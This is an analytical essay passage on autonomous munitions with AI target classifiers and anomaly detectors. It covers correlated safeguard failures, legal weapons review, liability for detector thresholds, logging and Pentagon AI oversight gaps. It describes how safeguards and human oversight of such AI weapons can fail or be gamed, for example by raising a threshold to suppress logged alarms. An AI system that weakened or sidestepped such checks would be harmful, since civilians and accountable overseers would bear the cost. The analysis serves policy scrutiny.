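Supporters of autonomous weapons often reply that people make mistakes too. Arkin argues that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because robots have no fear or anger and don't need to protect themselves. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

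That survey is about misconduct, whereas the harvester example is about recognition. A machine that cannot act out of anger can still mistake the harvester's unloading pipe for a gun barrel.

Average error rates also don't show how errors cluster. Suppose a district has twenty equally common models of harvester. Human crews mistake 5% of harvesters for military vehicles, whatever the model. The munition never attacks nineteen of the models and always attacks the twentieth. Both have an average error rate of 5%. But if an army launches 500 munitions in an area where farmers use only the twentieth model, and each munition meets one harvester, the munitions would hit all 500 harvesters, whereas human crews would hit about 25. The crews could also warn one another after the first mistake. However, a software update could remove the error from the whole fleet of munitions at once, if somebody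 noticed it in time.

The legal duty is to do everything feasible in the particular attack, so human performance is the wrong standard. If a munition without a detector made as many mistakes as a human crew, and a cheap detector would halve that number, the army couldn't justify leaving the detector out by arguing that the munition already matched the crew. The comparison is more useful when a commander is choosing between the munition and a crew. Even then, it depends on what the crew can see, because a gunner with good binoculars has a clearer view than an operator with a heavily compressed picture.

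### What a legal reviewer would need to know

The army's lawyers need the detector to do much more than reduce harm, because the weapon's approval may depend on it. Additional Protocol I counts an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Suppose the reviewers find that the classifier labels farm machinery as howitzers so often that they couldn't approve the weapon for use over farmland. The army answers that the detector will catch those errors.

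The reviewers would then have to know how often the classifier and the detector fail on the same object. Suppose the munition encounters 100 harvesters. The classifier labels 40 of them as a type on the target list, and the detector misses 10 of the 100. If the failures are unrelated, the munition attacks about 4 harvesters. If the detector misses the 10 that look most like howitzers, the munition attacks all 10.

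The miss rate is 10% in both cases, and a supplier would probably quote that figure. The reviewers need the miss rate among the 40 harvesters that the munition would otherwise attack, which could be anywhere from 0% to 25%. A detector that uses the classifier's own features will probably miss more than 10% of these harvesters, because if the network has discarded whatever distinguishes a harvester from a howitzer, neither the classifier nor the detector can use it.

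The same problem affects any combination of safeguards. Suppose the munition has three, and each fails in 10% of cases. If they fail independently, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. If a shared condition makes all three fail in 5% of cases, and they fail independently the rest of the time, each can still have an overall failure rate of 10%. But all three then fail together in about 5% of cases, fifty times as often.

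A single condition can undermine more than one safeguard. Jamming can block both the operator's reply and the satellite signal that the position check relies on. Fog gives the operator the same poor picture that confused the detector. A time limit is less vulnerable to these shared failures, but it can't identify an object as a harvester.

Reviewers approve weapons that sometimes fail, and the army could fairly object that nobody demands perfect knowledge of artillery shells. But the detector's failures are harder to predict than a shell's, because its miss rate depends on what people happen to drive across the field. Gunners can measure how shells scatter and expect the next shell to behave much like the last one.

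Testing can't fully establish how often the detector will miss unfamiliar objects, because a measured miss rate applies only to objects like those in the test. If testers can list the civilian machines in a district and measure the miss rate for each, the developers could have trained the classifier on them. The detector matters most for machines that nobody listed, which have no measured miss rate.

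Testers can still learn something by hiding whole kinds of machine from the developers. Suppose they try twenty hidden kinds, and the detector does worst on beet harvesters, missing 60% of them. If the next unknown kind of machine is a random draw from the same pool as those twenty, there is a 1 in 21 chance that the detector does even worse on it. A reviewer might not find this reassuring, since the worst miss rate so far is already 60%.

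A detector could support approval for a narrow use, such as attacking a tank column in an area that almost all civilians have left, where it would protect the occasional straggler. Over farmland at harvest time, the weapon's lawfulness would depend on the detector's error rate there, which the reviewers don't know. A detector also doesn't help judge whether an attack is proportionate. If a family is sitting in a car beside a correctly identified tank, the tank should not trigger the detector.

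A detector that keeps learning in use would be even harder to approve. Lundgren and Wood argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that armed forces almost certainly can't carry out the required testing on weapons that learn in real time and may alter their own program. If the munition's detector learned during the flight that harvesters are normal in this district, it would stop flagging them, and its behavior would no longer match what the reviewers had approved.

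Changes between flights are easier to control, but someone has to decide which ones are substantial enough to need a new senior review under the Pentagon's directive. A programme office could easily decide that a higher threshold isn't. There was also little precedent as of 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review, according to Human Rights Watch.

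### What governments and campaigners would accept

In its 2021 position, the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted strict limits, such as using them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The munition over the farmland would breach that limit with or without a detector. The ICRC also wanted effective human supervision, with people able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Referring a decision to a human could help with that, but only when the detector flags something.

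The advocacy organization Article 36, named after the provision on legal reviews, puts more weight on the user's knowledge. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, it objects that the draft lacked a clear requirement for users to understand a weapon and its potential effects in the context of use. A commander who knows that the munition has an anomaly detector but not what the detector misses would hardly meet such a requirement. Article 36 also warns that automation bias could make human decisions merely nominal, which fairly describes the decisions of an operator who approves every referral.

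The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those that work without meaningful human control. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons under strict rules. The munition targets vehicles, though the vehicles have crews, so the ban on weapons without meaningful human control is probably more relevant. In the example with 10,000 candidate engagements, the munition refers 585 to an operator and decides on the other 9,415 alone. A campaigner would say that a human should control the munition, but here the detector controls when the human is involved.

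The United States sees less of a problem. Its directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch objected that neither version of the directive explains what level is appropriate or who decides. American officials have long argued that people can exercise this judgment through a weapon's design, testing and rules of use, without approving each target. On that view, the detector is one more way to carry out the commander's intentions, and a referral is useful but not essential. The United States has also argued in Geneva since 2018 that autonomy can reduce civilian harm.

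These positions differ on how much human control a lawful weapon needs, so a better detector would not settle the dispute. Even if the detector never missed a novel object, the campaigners would still object to the other 9,415 decisions.

### Who answers for the threshold

Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An engineer who set the detector's threshold at 0.50 two years before the war did not plan or decide upon the attack in the ordinary sense, but that threshold determines how much doubt is allowed before the munition aborts or refers to a human. A commander who can't see or change the threshold has delegated part of the decision to an engineer who knows nothing about the district being attacked.

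Letting every commander choose the detector's setting freely is risky, because a commander under fire will want fewer aborted attacks. It seems more defensible for the armed force to test several settings, allow a range for each kind of terrain, and make the commander choose within it. The control should describe the consequences of each setting in plain terms, such as "misses about one novel object in ten", because a commander can't work them out from a number like "0.50".

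This works only if commanders understand what they are choosing. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that human judgement over a military AI system requires a robust understanding of its operating boundaries. He expects that understanding to come from development, rigorous testing and training.

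In Arkin's design, an operator who wants to override the governor's decision and fire must explicitly accept responsibility and give a reason, which the system records. This makes it harder to approve an attack by habit. The record could also help the army's lawyers blame the most junior person involved.

The operator's criminal liability would depend on what they knew. An operator who looks at a clear picture of a harvester and approves the attack may have committed a war crime. One who approves without looking, after weeks of referrals that nearly all showed tanks, has been careless. In the Galić case, the judges held that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless attacks but not negligent ones. The careless operator might therefore escape conviction, even though the referral system's designers could have predicted the carelessness.

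A commander who switches the detector off before a flight over farmland has consciously accepted a risk, so recklessness is easier to argue. The argument might still fail at the International Criminal Court, whose statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, the state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations, even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

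### What the logs prove

Any of these judgements would need a record. Suppose investigators recover this entry after the strike: "14:03:22, howitzer 78%, score 0.62, threshold 0.70, no alarm". By itself, it suggests that the detector simply missed the harvester. If they also find that somebody raised the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 that morning, the miss looks like the result of a decision. The investigators would want to know who made the change, what that person knew about the harvest and whether anyone had tested the new setting.

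The record therefore has to cover changes to the settings as well as scores. It should include the software version, the state of the radio link, the default and, if possible, the image. Investigators can then rerun the detector on the image at the old threshold and have an expert judge what was visible. Otherwise they have to rely on a score from the detector, whose accuracy they are trying to establish.

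The log entry proves only that the software computed a value of 0.62, not that the operator understood the setting or that an object was familiar whenever the detector raised no alarm. The munition also has to transmit the record before impact, which jamming may prevent. The army under investigation owns the log, so outsiders would need protection against later editing, such as a digital signature on each entry and a copy held by an independent body.

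Logging could also lead an army that worries about lawsuits to protect itself by raising the detector's threshold until the alarms stopped. An attack that follows a logged alarm is evidence against the army and looks much worse than an attack without one.

### Safer weapons in riskier places

A detector may also change where commanders are willing to use the munition. Suppose that without a detector they fly it only over nearly empty land, where 0.1% of candidates are novel. In 10,000 engagements, the munition attacks 10 novel objects. With a detector that catches 90% of novel objects, they start flying it over farmland, where 10% of candidates are novel. In another 10,000 engagements, the munition encounters 1,000 novel objects and attacks 100 of them, ten times as many as before, even though the detector works as advertised.

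It is uncertain whether commanders would behave this way. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safer cars had led Americans to drive more dangerously, which moved some of the harm onto pedestrians. Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. The comparison is still uncomfortable because the commander would gain from using the weapon over a wider area, while the farmers would bear the extra risk.

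KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* quotes a January 2026 speech in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the national-security risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". An official who holds that view could treat a detector as permission to field a weapon sooner. A rule could counter this by requiring armed forces to decide where a weapon may be used as if it had no detector, and to treat any harm the detector prevents as an added benefit. This would rule out some lawful attacks, but it would remove the incentive to overstate what the detector can do.

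### What officials expect after deployment

A threshold that was right in summer may be wrong once it snows, so the detector remains a safeguard only while someone keeps checking it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published some evidence on this in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined one AI project from each of ten parts of the Department of Defense. The projects included automatic target recognition, the same kind of task the munition's classifier performs.

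*GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a survey of ten Pentagon AI projects that ran from June to August 2025. Seven of the ten respondents said their system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three said they didn't know. Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not. GAO cautioned that these results can't be generalized to the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

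Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that some of the projects were at an early stage, so the three uncertain answers may be less worrying than they sound. Even the seven positive answers may not be fully reassuring, because "continuous monitoring" of outputs, like the monitoring that the directive requires, doesn't have to happen on board or in time to stop an attack.

Monitoring is one of the aims in the department's six tenets for responsible AI, but the tenets come from a 2021 memo, which Czyz pointed out is not a department instruction. Four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements didn't match the tenets. But EconoTimes reports that all ten had taken at least one step on governance, and that nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

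The Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help them, had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely that they would fill the rest while the office was being reorganized. Military Times adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still unfinished in April. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said closer collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that period.

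The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October.
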